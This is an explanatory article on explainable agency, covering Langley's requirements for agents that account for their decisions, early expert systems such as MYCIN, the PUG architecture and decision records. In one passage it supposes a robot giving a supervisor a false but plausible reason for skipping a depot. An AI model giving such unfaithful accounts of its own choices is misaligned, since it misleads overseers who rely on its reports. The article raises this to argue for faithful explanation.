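# Explainable agency: how an autonomous agent can account for what it did

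## What an explainable agent must be able to do

Explainable agency is the ability of an autonomous agent to give, on request, the reasons for its activities. An agent here is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses its own actions to pursue an aim, such as a robot, a self-driving car, a character in a computer game, or a program that works through a task with software tools. *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Langley, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term. The two-page paper presents a challenge to other researchers and reports no working system.

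Their main example is a military robot that plans and carries out a mission with little or no outside contact, then gives a summary report at a debriefing and answers a human supervisor's questions about particular choices. A recommender system, such as software that suggests films, is easier to explain because there is only one choice to account for, and the data behind it are still available when the viewer asks. The robot may have made hundreds of choices over several hours, many based on information that has since changed, and the later ones may make sense only in light of the earlier ones. Langley and colleagues judged the robot's behaviour harder to explain without measuring the difference, but people who built simulated soldiers and pilots had already come to a similar view from practice. Taylor, Knudsen and Holt (2006) observed in *Explaining Agent Behavior* that such an agent plans,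 acts, combines data and keeps track of its situation throughout a mission, and that this breadth makes its behaviour harder to explain than an expert system's.

### The basic terms in one example

Suppose a robot has orders to photograph a bridge and then a fuel depot, and to be back before dark. Those are its goals, the outcomes it acts to bring about. It compares a four-kilometre river road with a seven-kilometre ridge track and chooses a plan, a sequence of steps that begins along the river road. It photographs the bridge but finds the road beyond it flooded. It returns without seeing the depot because its battery would not have lasted on the ridge track.

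The execution trace is the time-ordered record of what the robot observed and did in one run. It shows the robot turning round at the flood, but not that the robot had considered and rejected the ridge track a moment earlier, unless the designers had the system record that too. A decision record describes a single choice, including the situation, the options, how the agent rated them, which one it took and why. An episodic memory stores particular situations, decisions and events so that the agent can recall them later.

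A second robot might do the same job without a plan. Its policy, the rule that maps its situation to its next action, could be a neural network that takes in a camera image and a battery reading and outputs "turn left". This robot may never have compared two routes, so it may have no comparison to record.

Suppose the supervisor asks why the robot skipped the depot. "I expected the battery to run out on the ridge track" is a faithful answer because it matches what the robot did and what caused it. "I saw signs of enemy troops near the depot" is false, but it might satisfy the supervisor just as well because it is plausible, meaning that it sounds convincing to a person. An answer can also be faithful without being plausible. For example, few supervisors would get anything from a printout of the route planner's cost values.

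Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, a paper chiefly about agents that justify themselves by social norms, counts an account as an explanation only if it gives genuine insight into why the agent acted. This rules out a plausible story made up afterwards, such as the second robot's. The agent must therefore make its decisions in a transparent way in the first place, and Langley concludes that "opaque policies induced from large training sets will not suffice". One can object that people are not held to this standard, and Langley concedes that human reports after the fact are seldom perfect, though they often help others understand a decision. There is still a practical reason for the strict standard, because a supervisor who believes the story about enemy troops will expect the robot to go to the depot next time, when the area is quiet, and will be wrong if the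 battery is low again.

### The task and the four abilities

Langley and colleagues set out the task as one would specify a piece of software, by what goes in and what must come out. The agent receives a complex set of objectives that require activity over an extended time, together with background knowledge about the categories, relations and activities that bear on them. From this it must produce:

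- records of the decisions it made while generating a plan, carrying it out and monitoring progress;
- summary reports, in terms accessible to people, of its "mental and physical activities";
- understandable answers to questions about specific choices and the reasons for them.

The specification assumes an agent that plans by search (comparing where possible sequences of actions lead), acts on the plan and changes it when necessary. The general definition of explainable agency is broader and includes any agent that can give its reasons.

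An explainable agent needs four abilities. The first is to explain the decisions it made during planning, including the alternatives it considered, what it expected from each, and why it preferred one. The expectations matter because a sensible choice can turn out badly. If a robot takes a river road that floods, a supervisor who knows the robot expected the road to be dry will judge the choice differently from one who knows only about the flood.

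The agent must also report the actions it took, in as much detail as the listener wants, and relate them to its inferences, goals and plans. "I photographed the bridge and had to leave out the depot" may be enough for a commander, while an engineer may want to know every turn it made. Langley and colleagues think such reports are especially important for robots in minefields, in the ocean and in space, presumably because nobody else is there to see what happened.

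When events depart from the plan, the agent must be able to explain how they differed, how it adapted and why. It must also be able to identify courses of action that look better in hindsight and say what it would have done had the situation been different. No record of the mission contains the answer to "what would you have done if the road had been dry but the bridge guarded?", so the agent has to reason afresh, using the same knowledge and criteria it used at the time.

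Finally, the agent must convey its decisions and reasons through concepts that people use, such as beliefs, goals and activities. It can store them in another form as long as it can translate them. Langley and colleagues add that people often organise these concepts in hierarchies, and that an agent that does the same can give a short account first and let the listener ask for more detail.

They say that an agent with all four abilities may still explain itself badly. So they also wanted criteria for judging the quality of its explanations, including how people rate its answers and how well people can predict what it will do next.

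### Three elements and four steps

Langley and colleagues name three elements that a builder would have to put into an explainable agent. One is a content representation, the terms and structures in which the agent encodes states, goals, plans, choices and its criteria for choosing. Ordinary planning software already has terms for places and actions. Langley and colleagues also ask for a notation for the choices that came up during the search and the agent's reasons for deciding them as it did. They expect the representation to need both symbols ("road flooded") and numbers (expected battery use).

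The agent should also have an episodic memory that holds the states, actions and values it considered while planning, the traces of execution, and the anomalies that led it to revise the plan. These contents resemble the think-aloud protocols that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon collected from people solving problems, except that the agent keeps its protocol in memory until someone asks. Finally, the agent must be able to interpret a question, at least in a restricted form of natural language, find the relevant structures in its episodic memory, and report them comprehensibly. It may ask the questioner to clarify, and the questioner may ask for more detail.

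Langley later divided the same work into four steps, which follow the life of a single decision:

1. Generate: while planning and while acting, the agent considers alternatives, evaluates them and selects one, and this process leaves traces.
2. Store: it saves the choices and the reasons in an episodic memory, with an index that will let it find them again.
3. Retrieve: it turns a question into cues and uses them to fetch the alternatives, their evaluations and the final choice.
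4. Communicate: it picks out what bears on the question, translates that into an understandable form and gives no more detail than the answer needs.

An omission early on is hard to repair later. If the robot discarded its comparison of the two routes, even the most fluent language generator can only produce a guess at the reason, unless the agent works through the decision again. The index in the second step is easy to overlook, but even a complete log of a long mission is of little use in a debriefing if the agent cannot find the moment relevant to a question about the depot.

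None of the steps required wholly new technology, since methods for planning, monitoring execution, answering questions and storing episodes already existed in 2017. Langley notes that work on analogical planning, in which a planner reuses remembered solutions, had dealt with storage, indexing and retrieval, though never for self-report. Yet Langley and colleagues knew of no system that had all four abilities. This was partly due to how earlier programs explained themselves.

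### What expert systems could explain

The best-known early attempt was MYCIN, an expert system that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to diagnose infections and advise on antibiotics. It drew conclusions by chaining together if-then rules that its builders had obtained from specialists. Explanation started as a debugging aid. According to the team's history, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the rule under consideration in LISP, the language MYCIN was written in. The team then had the rules translated into English for doctors. Randy Davis turned the command into WHY, which a user could repeat to trace the reasoning rule by rule up to the program's top goal, and added HOW to trace it back down. When the group later surveyed 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation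 program.

Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, prints a typical exchange between a doctor and MYCIN. MYCIN asks whether the patient is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor types WHY, and MYCIN replies that the answer will help to settle whether the patient is immunosuppressed. When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN replies that this is relevant to whether the patient has received corticosteroids. After a third WHY, it replies that steroids are relevant to which organism is causing the meningitis. MYCIN shows the rule it was using with each reply.

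MYCIN's replies are faithful, but they leave out what a learner most needs. One of its rules forbids tetracycline for children under eight because the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Neither fact appears in the rule, and the program could apply the rule correctly without them. Clancey noticed this problem while building GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students from MYCIN's rules, and found it "completely surprising" how little the explanations could help a student. Some of MYCIN's behaviour had no medical reason. It tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, so the correct explanation for why it had considered one kind of meningitis before another would have been the way the rules were numbered.

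Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, found much the same in a program that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis. Its explanations were its own code and execution trace, turned into English. When asked how it had checked a patient's thyroid function, the program listed every operation, including several that only kept its internal lists up to date. The one medically important fact, that it was about to lower the dose, appeared as setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. In informal trials in 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows use the program and ask questions aloud. When one of them asked the reason for a temporary reduction, Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was due for surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The program had no access to that reason because its programmers had used the knowledge to write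 the code but had not included it in the program. The program could run without it, just as someone can bake a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

By the end of the 1980s, the problems with explanations that replayed a chain of rules were familiar, and *Explanation and dialogue* (Gilbert, 1989) lists them. These explanations mirrored the structure of the knowledge base, which users often found hard to follow. They were long and repetitive, gave minute detail to people who wanted an overview, and took no account of what the user already knew. Gilbert thought they helped engineers debug the system but had limited value for most other people. A more serious gap, for an agent that has to account for options it did not take, was that the record contained only the rules that had fired. It left out rules the program had tried and found inapplicable, so it could not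 be used to answer "why not?" questions.

Swartout's remedy was to have a second program write the advisor from medical facts and principles of treatment, and keep a record of how it derived each piece of code. The system could then use that record to answer a doctor who asked "why". Neches, Swartout and Moore, in *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems*, generalised the diagnosis, tracing poor explanations to a failure to represent the knowledge and reasoning behind a system's design. In the same line of work, Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, gave an early statement of what this report calls faithfulness. They put "fidelity" first among their requirements, meaning that an explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning. To guarantee this, the system must compose the explanation from the same sources it uses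 to solve problems. Text that a programmer has written in advance is inadequate because it stays the same when the program changes.

A robot's supervisor may want to know what led the system to its conclusion in a particular case, or why the rule it followed is a good one. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, described answers to the second question as design rationales given after the fact, which help people to understand why someone wrote a rule and to improve it, but do not prove it correct.

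In 1993, Swartout and Johanna Moore called for better explanation in expert systems, and Langley and colleagues later extended that call to agents. They objected that the older work had dealt mainly with single decisions, such as one diagnosis, whereas an agent acts over a long period.

### Full Spectrum Command

Two earlier systems had come closer. Debrief, from 1994, explained the decisions of simulated fighter pilots. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) describes the second, the explanation feature of Full Spectrum Command, a training game for US Army infantry captains. The player plans a mission for about 120 simulated soldiers in a town, directs it, and then reviews it. The game's software breaks each order into levels of smaller tasks and assigns a smaller unit of soldiers at each level. For example, it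 splits "clear building" into "secure building perimeter" and "assault building", then divides the assault by floor and each floor by room.

During the mission, the game logs time-stamped events: shots fired, units formed or changed, and tasks assigned or updated. A mission of half an hour to two hours produces thousands or tens of thousands of entries. In the review, the player can move to any moment, click on a soldier and choose from a menu of five questions about that soldier's platoon: its mission, mission status, organisation, number of soldiers and amount of ammunition. The software answers by filling in a sentence template from the log. The player might learn that 2nd platoon is clearing a building, with 1st squad securing the perimeter and 2nd squad waiting to begin the assault.

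This is a record of extended activity that people could question afterwards, but the answers nearly all concern what happened. Van Lent and colleagues say that the system cannot answer "Why do I need to secure the perimeter before I assault the building?" The developers had entered the order of the two tasks but not the reason for it, as with the tetracycline rule. Early versions also explained the behaviour of squads and fire teams, but the developers removed those explanations, partly to keep the captains' attention on their platoons and partly because the explanations revealed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. There is also no evidence that the explanations helped anyone. When the Army Research Institute evaluated the game in 2003, 60 per cent of the soldiers rated its training value as high, but the results did not mention the explanation feature.

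In 2017, Langley and colleagues named Debrief and Full Spectrum Command as the most relevant earlier work. Their main criticism was that the agents in both systems reacted to events using knowledge people had given them and did not generate their own plans. Langley added in 2019 that the systems linked actions to objectives but did not explain why some activities were preferable to others. The two criticisms are related, since an agent that never compares plans has no preference to report. The 2017 paper also overstated the systems' abilities when it said that both could answer counterfactual queries. Van Lent and colleagues state that Full Spectrum Command, unlike Debrief, ran no "what if" simulations.

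Van Lent and colleagues had proposed that developers encode the basic principles of the domain and let an automated planner derive the behaviour from them. The system could then answer the deeper questions by retracing the derivation. This extends Swartout's remedy from medical advice to soldiers, and the 2017 proposal likewise assumes agents that plan. Taylor and colleagues, addressing the same gap, held that a trace of behaviour is clearly not enough to answer users' questions, and added separate stores of knowledge about the domain and the reasons behind the agent's design. In a trial of twelve people, those given the fuller explanations were better at describing the agent's unseen decisions, but with six people in each condition this is only an encouraging sign.

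### How the field took up the proposal

*Explainable Agents and Robots*, a systematic review by Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019), shows that research on the subject grew quickly after 2015. They collected 303 papers and kept 62, two from 2009 and eighteen from 2018. They adopted the term explainable agency, with "goal-driven" explanation as a synonym, and distinguished it from "data-driven" explanation, which tries to show how a machine-learning model got from its input data to an output and had received most of the attention in explainable AI.

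The review arranges the work in three phases, which it takes from an earlier paper. Generation produces an explanation of why the agent did something, communication settles what to give the user and in what form, and reception concerns how well the user understands it. Langley's four steps use some of the same words differently. For Langley, an agent generates explanatory content while it is deciding, before anyone has asked, whereas in the review, generation means composing the explanation itself. Reception has no counterpart in Langley's steps. Anjomshoae and colleagues also drew a loop from reception back to generation, because an explanation may take more than one exchange. Moore and Paris had made a similar point in 1991, when they required explanation systems to handle follow-up questions. The three phases leave out memory, since none of the nine tasks the review breaks them into is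 storing decisions or retrieving them.

Its findings on the papers themselves are sobering:

| What the review looked at | What it found in the 62 papers |
|---|---|
| Method of producing explanations | 22 papers did not state one explicitly; 18 used a custom-made method |
| Theory of how people explain | 39 papers relied on none |
| Form of presentation | text in 47% of cases, speech in 3% |
| Fit to the individual user | 10% adapted to the user, a further 6% to user and context |
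| Evaluation | 59% ran a user study, 32% had no evaluation |

Many of the user studies used scenarios much simpler than debriefing a robot after a mission. Only four of the papers offered explanations that might not follow the agent's actual reasoning. This is limited evidence that explanations are usually faithful, because the review excluded work on explaining black-box models, where such explanations are probably more common.

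*Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, a later review by Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021), extends the idea to agents that its originators had not had in mind. It repeats the example of the debriefed robot, now on an exploration task, and restates the four abilities almost in full. It then applies the framework to deliberative agents, which plan ahead with a model of the world; reactive agents, which respond to events one action at a time; and hybrids of the two. The reactive group includes agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn a policy through trial, error and reward. Sado and colleagues also accept explanations that do not follow the reasoning behind the decision, a kind that Langley had ruled out two years before.

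## Choosing what the agent represents

An agent can report only what it encodes or can infer from what it encodes. MYCIN could not tell a doctor about damage to growing bones because nothing in its rules represented bones, and wording its explanations better would not have helped. Designers therefore determine much of what an agent can explain when they choose the terms in which it describes its surroundings, options and preferences. Some methods try to reconstruct reasons that the agent never represented, though researchers disagree about whether the results count as explanations.

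### The layers of content

Langley and colleagues divided this content into layers in 2017. The bottom layer contains terms for the domain's concepts, relations and activities, which let the agent describe states and actions in a way people understand. Larger structures hold its plans and execution traces. The content above these covers the options the agent had at each choice, the one it selected and the criteria it used. The table fills in the layers for the robot on the bridge mission, using invented details.

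| Layer | What the robot might encode | A question it could then answer |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts and relations | the river road is flooded; water 0.6 m deep | What did you find beyond the bridge? |
| Activities | photograph the bridge; 4 minutes | What did you do there? |
| Plans and execution traces | the steps it intended and the steps it took, with times | Where did you depart from the plan? |
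| Options | take the ridge track to the depot; go home | What else could you have done? |
| Selection | go home | What did you decide? |
| Criteria | never run out of power; battery expected to fail 1 km short on the ridge track | Why did you go home? |

The robot could complete most of its mission without storing anything from the last three rows. Once its planner has found a route, for example, it can discard the routes it rejected and the robot will still drive well. A designer can therefore easily leave these layers out, as the developers of Full Spectrum Command did.

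Missing lower-level concepts also limit what an agent can explain. Suppose the robot has no concept of a flood and registers only that the penalty for crossing the next square on its map has risen from 1 to 50. It will still turn round at the same place, and it may have a complete record of its options and their scores, but the best explanation it can give is that the penalty rose. If it could report that the square was flooded, the supervisor would know the reason, and the depth of the water would help the supervisor judge whether a heavier vehicle could get through.

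### Single actions or whole plans

In 2019 Langley considered whether an agent should explain individual actions or larger structures such as plans. Two of the paper's examples, both about a self-driving car, suggest different answers. If a passenger asks why the car followed a certain route, it should answer that the route had few lights and stop signs and was still reasonably short, which is a fact about the whole journey. If someone asks why it swerved into another car, it should answer that this was the only way to avoid hitting a jaywalker, an explanation that doesn't depend on the rest of the journey.

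Langley favoured plans, predicting that people would find explanations based on them more familiar and easier to understand. The paper does not test this prediction, but it gives practical arguments for using plans. When a plan goes wrong, the agent can still explain why it changed the plan and how the new one dealt with the surprise. Some planners also describe a task at several levels, which makes it easy to vary the detail of an explanation. Goal-plan trees, which break a goal into subgoals and actions, have the same advantage.

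The argument for explaining single actions is that many agents choose them one at a time. A reactive agent has no plan, so any plan it cited would be made up. It may be able to say truthfully what favoured a left turn at a given moment. After a long mission, though, a supervisor would have hundreds of such answers and would have to guess the purpose that connected them. The 2017 proposal covers both kinds of agent, since its requirement to give reasons for selections applies whether the agent weighed individual steps or entire paths. A designer who wants faithful answers should have the agent explain decisions at the level at which it made them.

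### Goals or numbers

An agent also needs a basis for preferring one course of action to another. Planning researchers usually give the agent symbolic goals, often logical expressions such as "the robot is at the depot", which are either true or false. Game-playing programs more often use an evaluation function, which scores a position by adding up weighted features. In chess, these features might include the number of pieces on each side and the safety of each king.

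Goals make good reasons because they give a chain of actions an explicit end point. An explanation such as "I turned left to get to the depot" is easy to follow. However, Michael Wellman and Jon Doyle argued in 1991 that goals are an insufficient basis for choosing actions. If two routes both lead to the depot, the goal of reaching it is no reason to prefer either one. If a robot can reach the bridge or the depot but not both, its two goals do not determine which to give up. Their argument was about choice, but it also applies to explanation. In such cases, an agent that cites only its goal leaves out whatever else determined its choice.

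Wellman and Doyle thought that utilities, numbers expressing how desirable an outcome is, were a more adequate basis for choice than goals, though utilities lacked many of the computational advantages of goals. Langley valued numeric functions in explanation because they show how a plan handles trade-offs. But a score alone is of little use to a listener because it does not show what was good or bad about the plan. Langley therefore thought it promising to attach numeric functions to goals, and cited an agent architecture, PUG, that already did so.

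### PUG, a hybrid design

PUG is a cognitive architecture, a general framework for building agents that takes its main assumptions from psychology, such as the separation of long-term from short-term memory. *A Unified Formalism for Constructing Embodied Agents* (Langley, Katz and Sridharan, 2023) sets out the notation developers use to write PUG's knowledge. The paper's example is a simulated robot that must get past obstacles to reach a target.

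A concept in PUG is a rule that turns measurements into a symbolic relation. The rule for being "at" an object takes the distance to the object and subtracts the radius of the robot and the radius of the object, which leaves the gap *d* between them. It then scores how well the relation holds:

match = 1 − *d*/10 if *d* is at most 10, and 0 otherwise.

For a robot of radius 0.15 whose centre is 2 units from the centre of an object of radius 0.4, the gap is 1.45 and the match score is about 0.85. If the score exceeds a threshold, the agent adds the relation to its beliefs.

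The scale that developers choose affects what the agent's words mean. In *Motion Planning and Continuous Control in a Unified Cognitive Architecture*, Langley and Katz (2022) let the match for "facing" an object fall to zero at 45 degrees, so an object 14 degrees to one side scored 0.69. Under the 2023 rule, the match reaches zero only at 180 degrees, and the same object scores 0.92. A person who hears "I was facing the object" may have a stricter idea of facing than the developer had.

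Motives attach utilities to these relations. Being at the target is worth 10, which the agent counts once. Running into an obstacle is worth −20, which the agent counts on every processing cycle while the overlap lasts. A belief with a high utility that is not yet true serves as a goal. The symbol and the number belong to the same structure, so the agent has a term for what it wants and a measure of how much it wants it.

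PUG compares plans by simulating them. Its skills, such as moving towards an object or turning to face it, set the robot's speed and turning rate. Its processes, another set of rules, predict how the scene will change as the robot moves. PUG applies both sets of rules repeatedly, without moving the robot, to work out the path a plan would produce, and uses the motives to score the path as it goes.

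Langley and Katz gave the robot a target that lay beyond three obstacles. Its initial plan, to turn towards the target and drive there, had an average utility of −1.137 because the simulated path ran through an obstacle. PUG tried passing that obstacle on the left and on the right. Each path hit another obstacle and scored −0.652, so PUG picked one at random. It then tried two ways round the next obstacle, which scored 0.097 and 0.090, and chose the higher-scoring plan.

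A faithful account of this run would include some unimpressive answers. If asked why it went round the first obstacle on that side, the robot would have to say that both sides scored the same and it chose by chance. If asked whether it had found the best route, it would have to say that it did not know. PUG's search is greedy, meaning it keeps improving the plan that currently looks best, and Langley and Katz acknowledge that this does not guarantee the most efficient path.

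In ten earlier test missions, a PUG robot delivered sensors to sites among danger areas. It sometimes abandoned a goal because the side effects of achieving it would have offset the benefits. An agent with only goals could report only that it had not reached the site, whereas PUG's utilities contain the reason. The missions demonstrated planning and movement, and nobody questioned the robot afterwards. The abstract of Langley's talk *Integrating Plan Generation, Execution, and Monitoring for Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency* describes explanation as an ability the researchers planned to add to PUG.

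### Why this route? An invented example

Suppose a warehouse robot has to reach a shelf, but a stack of crates blocks the direct path. It can go around the left, close to a ladder where someone is working, or around the right, which is longer. The numbers below are invented, and for simplicity the robot adds utilities, whereas PUG would average them over time.

| | Left route | Right route |
|---|---|---|
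| Reaching the shelf | +10 | +10 |
| Distance, −0.1 per metre | 20 m: −2.0 | 26 m: −2.6 |
| Time within half a metre of the ladder, −1 per second | 3 s: −3.0 | 0 s: 0 |
| Total | 5.0 | 7.4 |

The robot goes right. If it could explain its choice only by its goals, it could say that it went right to reach the shelf, but that reason would apply equally to going left. With the scores it can say: "Both routes led to the shelf. The right-hand one was six metres longer, but the left-hand one would have kept me close to the ladder for three seconds, and I count that as worse." It can also say what would have changed its choice. Without the ladder the left route would score 8.0, so the robot would have chosen it if that route had required less than 0.6 seconds near the ladder.

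A planner that used only goals would do better if its designers gave it a second goal of staying at least half a metre from the ladder. It could then reject the left route and explain why. But if both routes passed too close, one for a second and the other for ten seconds, it could give no reason for choosing one over the other.

To give the longer answer, the robot must store each contribution to a route's total under a name that people recognise. If it stored only the totals, it could report which route scored better but not that the ladder made the difference. Even the full breakdown does not explain the weights. A second near the ladder counts as much as ten metres of driving because a developer chose that figure, perhaps after an accident. Unless the developer also encoded the reason, the robot cannot justify the figure.

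### How people explain what they do

The robot's answer contains a belief about each route, a desire to reach the shelf and a preference between two costs. People explain behavior in much the same terms. Knobe and Malle (2002), in *Self and Other in the Explanation of Behavior*, define reasons as the beliefs, desires and valuings in light of which someone formed an intention to act. In their example, Jessie punished her son, and two possible explanations are that she thought he had broken the window and that she is a tyrant. Only the belief is Jessie's reason, because she could have weighed it when deciding. She would hardly have thought, "I am a tyrant, therefore I should punish my son." Knobe and Malle assign her character to the causal history of her reason, the background that led her to have it.

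People explain unintentional events by citing their causes. *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007) compares "Anne studied for the test all night because she wanted to do well" with "Anne was nervous about the test results because she wanted to do well". Wanting to do well was Anne's reason for choosing to study, but it was only a cause of her nervousness, which she did not choose.

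Malle and colleagues tested their account in six studies of explanations that people gave in their own words. In the first, 139 psychology students wrote down the last explanation they had tried to give of their own behaviour or experience, and the last they had tried to give of someone else's. Coders then classified the explanations. For their own intentional acts, the students gave an average of 1.31 reasons and 0.62 causal histories. For other people's, they gave 0.70 and 1.14. Beliefs outnumbered desires by 0.90 to 0.56 when students explained themselves, but desires outnumbered beliefs by 0.74 to 0.32 when they explained others. In all six studies, people explaining themselves gave more reasons than causal histories. They also gave more beliefs than desires in all but one study, where the two were almost equal.

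Like a person explaining their own act, an explainable agent seems to need beliefs to report as well as goals. According to Malle and colleagues, beliefs include details of a decision that desires do not, such as the options the person rejected and the long-term consequences they considered. Langley and colleagues wanted the upper layers to contain similar details. For example, a supervisor can guess that the robot wanted to see the depot, but not that it expected its battery to fail on the ridge track.

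The studies offer little guidance on valuings because Malle and colleagues did not analyse them. The coders put them in a separate category only to keep them out of the comparison between beliefs and desires. It is unclear how often people would expect an answer like "I count that as worse", even though the robot's choice of route depends on that judgement.

Those studies concern how people explain other people's behaviour. In 2017, Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle extended the idea to machines. According to Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), they argued that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect explanations in the framework they use for human behaviour. This argument is an inference about expectations, but later evidence is consistent with it. In *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their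 behavior* (2025), 54 people explained what a self-driving vehicle did in 14 scenarios, and 356 people rated explanations for complexity, quality and trustworthiness. As the title indicates, people explained the behaviour partly by attributing purpose to the vehicles.

### Choosing the vocabulary

Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, recommend that robots explain their intentional actions with reasons, stated as beliefs and desires. Their other recommendations require the robot to encode whether it did something on purpose or by accident, because people expect a reason for an intentional action and a cause for an accident. A robot that accidentally drops a cup, for example, should say that its grip slipped. The robot must also record which desire led to an action, not just which desires the action could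 satisfy. And because robots perceive the world differently from people, it needs to describe objects in terms the listener can use, so "the object at 14 degrees" may have to become "the blue crate".

How an agent words a belief also matters. People explaining their actions often say "the plants were dry" rather than "I thought the plants were dry". In their first study, Malle and colleagues counted an average of 1.20 beliefs worded without a verb such as "thought" and 0.24 worded with one. Leaving out the verb suggests that the speaker still accepts the belief, and people include it to distance themselves from a mistake. A robot that turned back because it believed the road was flooded, and later learned that the road was dry, should therefore say "I thought the road was flooded". To do that, it has to keep what it believed at the time separate from what it believes now.

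Mental language is risky because people may attribute mental states to a robot that it doesn't have. Thellman and de Graaf showed 155 people a video in which someone moves a ball from one cup to another while a Pepper humanoid robot is looking away. Nineteen per cent said the robot acted as it did because it believed the person was deceiving it, although such robots arguably have no beliefs about other minds. In a negotiation task, these participants were also less willing to accept seemingly unfair offers from the robot. In PUG, "belief" refers to a definite entry with a score. If an agent has no such entries, the word may lead people to expect abilities it lacks.

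### Norms and justified agency

People often explain their actions by appealing to rules that apply to everyone. In one of Langley's examples, a pedestrian takes an indirect path to avoid walking across a neighbour's lawn. In another, a driver taking a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital speeds, runs red lights and even uses the pavement, but still takes care not to hit other cars. The driver later explains that the friend's life seemed to be in danger and that reaching the hospital mattered more than courtesy or traffic law.

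Langley says that a system has normative agency if it follows its society's norms as far as possible, and justified agency if it also explains its activities in terms of those norms. The driver explains almost everything in terms of norms, citing the laws the driver broke and the more important norm of saving a life. Even avoiding a crash mattered mainly because a crash would have kept the friend from the hospital.

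To give such an account, an agent would need to encode the norms. Designers can attach them to actions, as in "stop at red lights", or to outcomes, as in "nobody comes to harm", and can write them as logical rules or numeric values. Langley cites research suggesting that people reason in both ways. Fixed values would not be enough for the hospital drive, because the importance of a speed limit depends on the circumstances and the agent has to weigh norms against each other. The agent may also need to represent mitigating factors, which make a violation more acceptable without making it less serious. General norms, such as not causing needless emotional harm, require it to represent other people's mental states.

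Langley hypothesizes that any system with both explainable agency and normative agency will also have justified agency, without extra structures or processes, because an agent can treat a norm as another kind of goal. In PUG, for example, a developer might write a speed limit as a motive that subtracts utility on every cycle in which the car exceeds it. The agent would then consider the limit when planning, record its effect on the choice and report that effect, as the warehouse robot reported the ladder.

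Langley treats this as an empirical claim, though it can look true by definition, and gives several ways it might fail. Norms may require richer explanations than goals do. Planning with norms may require reasoning beyond goals and utilities, and questions about norms may need new kinds of answer. If norms turn out to differ from ordinary goals, developers may have to add separate mechanisms for them, which could interact with the explanation mechanisms in unexpected ways.

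Another of Langley's examples suggests how this could happen. A homeless person, asked why he begs instead of mugging someone, might answer that mugging is against the law. An agent designed to remove illegal options before comparing the rest would obey the law and could explain every choice it weighed. But it would have no record of rejecting the crime, so it could not cite the law as its reason. Langley's design avoids this by requiring the agent to consider norms while it evaluates plans and to store them with its decisions, which is a stronger condition than following norms and being able to explain decisions.

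Langley proposed testing the hypothesis with lesion studies, which compare how a system behaves with and without some of its parts. Researchers would extend one agent architecture to explain its past activities and, separately, to follow norms. Once each extension worked, they would combine the two and see whether the system could acceptably explain its actions in terms of norms. Langley suggested simulated city driving as a setting, since it mixes goals, laws, customs and moral demands. Nobody appears to have run this experiment. In 2022, Langley and Katz still listed urban driving with competing objectives as future work for PUG.

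The closest evidence concerns how people react to justifications. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments with 3,596 participants, in which robots faced conflicting norms and had to violate one of them. Justifications that named the norms and values an action upheld reduced moral disapproval and restored trust more than explanations that gave only the robot's reason for acting, even when participants disagreed with what the robot had done. The result gives designers a reason to encode norms, but it doesn't test Langley's hypothesis because the experiments measured the effect on listeners. A robot that had not considered any norms when it acted might reassure people just as well with the same sentences.

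## Recording decisions while the agent acts

Even an agent that represents its options and criteria can lose them. Planning software usually reuses its working memory each time it plans, so the comparison that led to a choice may exist for less than a second. The episodic memory that Langley and colleagues proposed has to record the options, their ratings and the reasons before the planner overwrites them. It also has to record the steps the agent takes and any surprises that change its plan.

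Ordinary software already keeps logs, but developers write them mainly to find faults. When the robot on the bridge mission reaches the flooded road, its log might gain three lines:

- 14:32:05, water depth 0.6 m
- 14:32:07, plan 4 cancelled, plan 5 started
- 14:32:09, heading 184°, speed 1.2 m/s

An engineer can see from these log lines when the robot turned round, but the ridge track doesn't appear because rejecting an option produces no event to log. The order of the lines suggests that the water led to the new plan, but nothing in them confirms it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to trace language-model agents, does not count order in time as a relation between steps, since one step can follow another without depending on it.

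### One decision record, field by field

A decision record for the same moment might look like this, with invented details.

| Field | Entry | Question the robot cannot answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Number, time, link | decision 31, 14:32:07; revises decision 12 | Which earlier choice did this replace? |
| Trigger | road flooded, 0.6 m; plan expected it dry | Why did you reconsider at that point? |
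| Situation | bridge photographed; battery 38%; sunset 17:10 | What did you know when you decided? |
| Goals and limits | photograph depot; return before dark; never run out of power | What were you trying to do? |
| Options | ridge track to depot; wait for the water to fall; go home | Did you think of waiting? |
| Expectations | ridge track: battery fails 1 km short; wait: home after dark; go home: arrive 15:27, battery 20% | What was wrong with the ridge track? |
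| Choice and reason | go home; only option within all limits | What did you decide, and on what grounds? |
| Decision-maker | route planner 2.3, map of 3 May | Would you decide the same way today? |
| Outcome, added later | home at 15:31, battery 17% | Did it turn out as you expected? |

The list of options is most useful when it is complete. If a complete list omits waiting, the supervisor can conclude that the robot never considered it, which points to a gap in the planner rather than a judgement about the flood. If the recorder saves only the two best options, the supervisor cannot tell whether the robot rejected waiting or never considered it. A planner may examine thousands of partial routes, so a practical recorder could save the final candidates in full and note how many others the planner discarded, and by which rule.

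Storing the reason separately lets an assessor check it against the expectations and the limits, from which anyone should be able to work it out. If the recorded reason does not follow from the other fields, the record is incomplete or the planner decided on some other basis. The outcome needs its own field because the robot learns it an hour later, and overwriting the forecast with the final battery reading would erase what the robot had expected.

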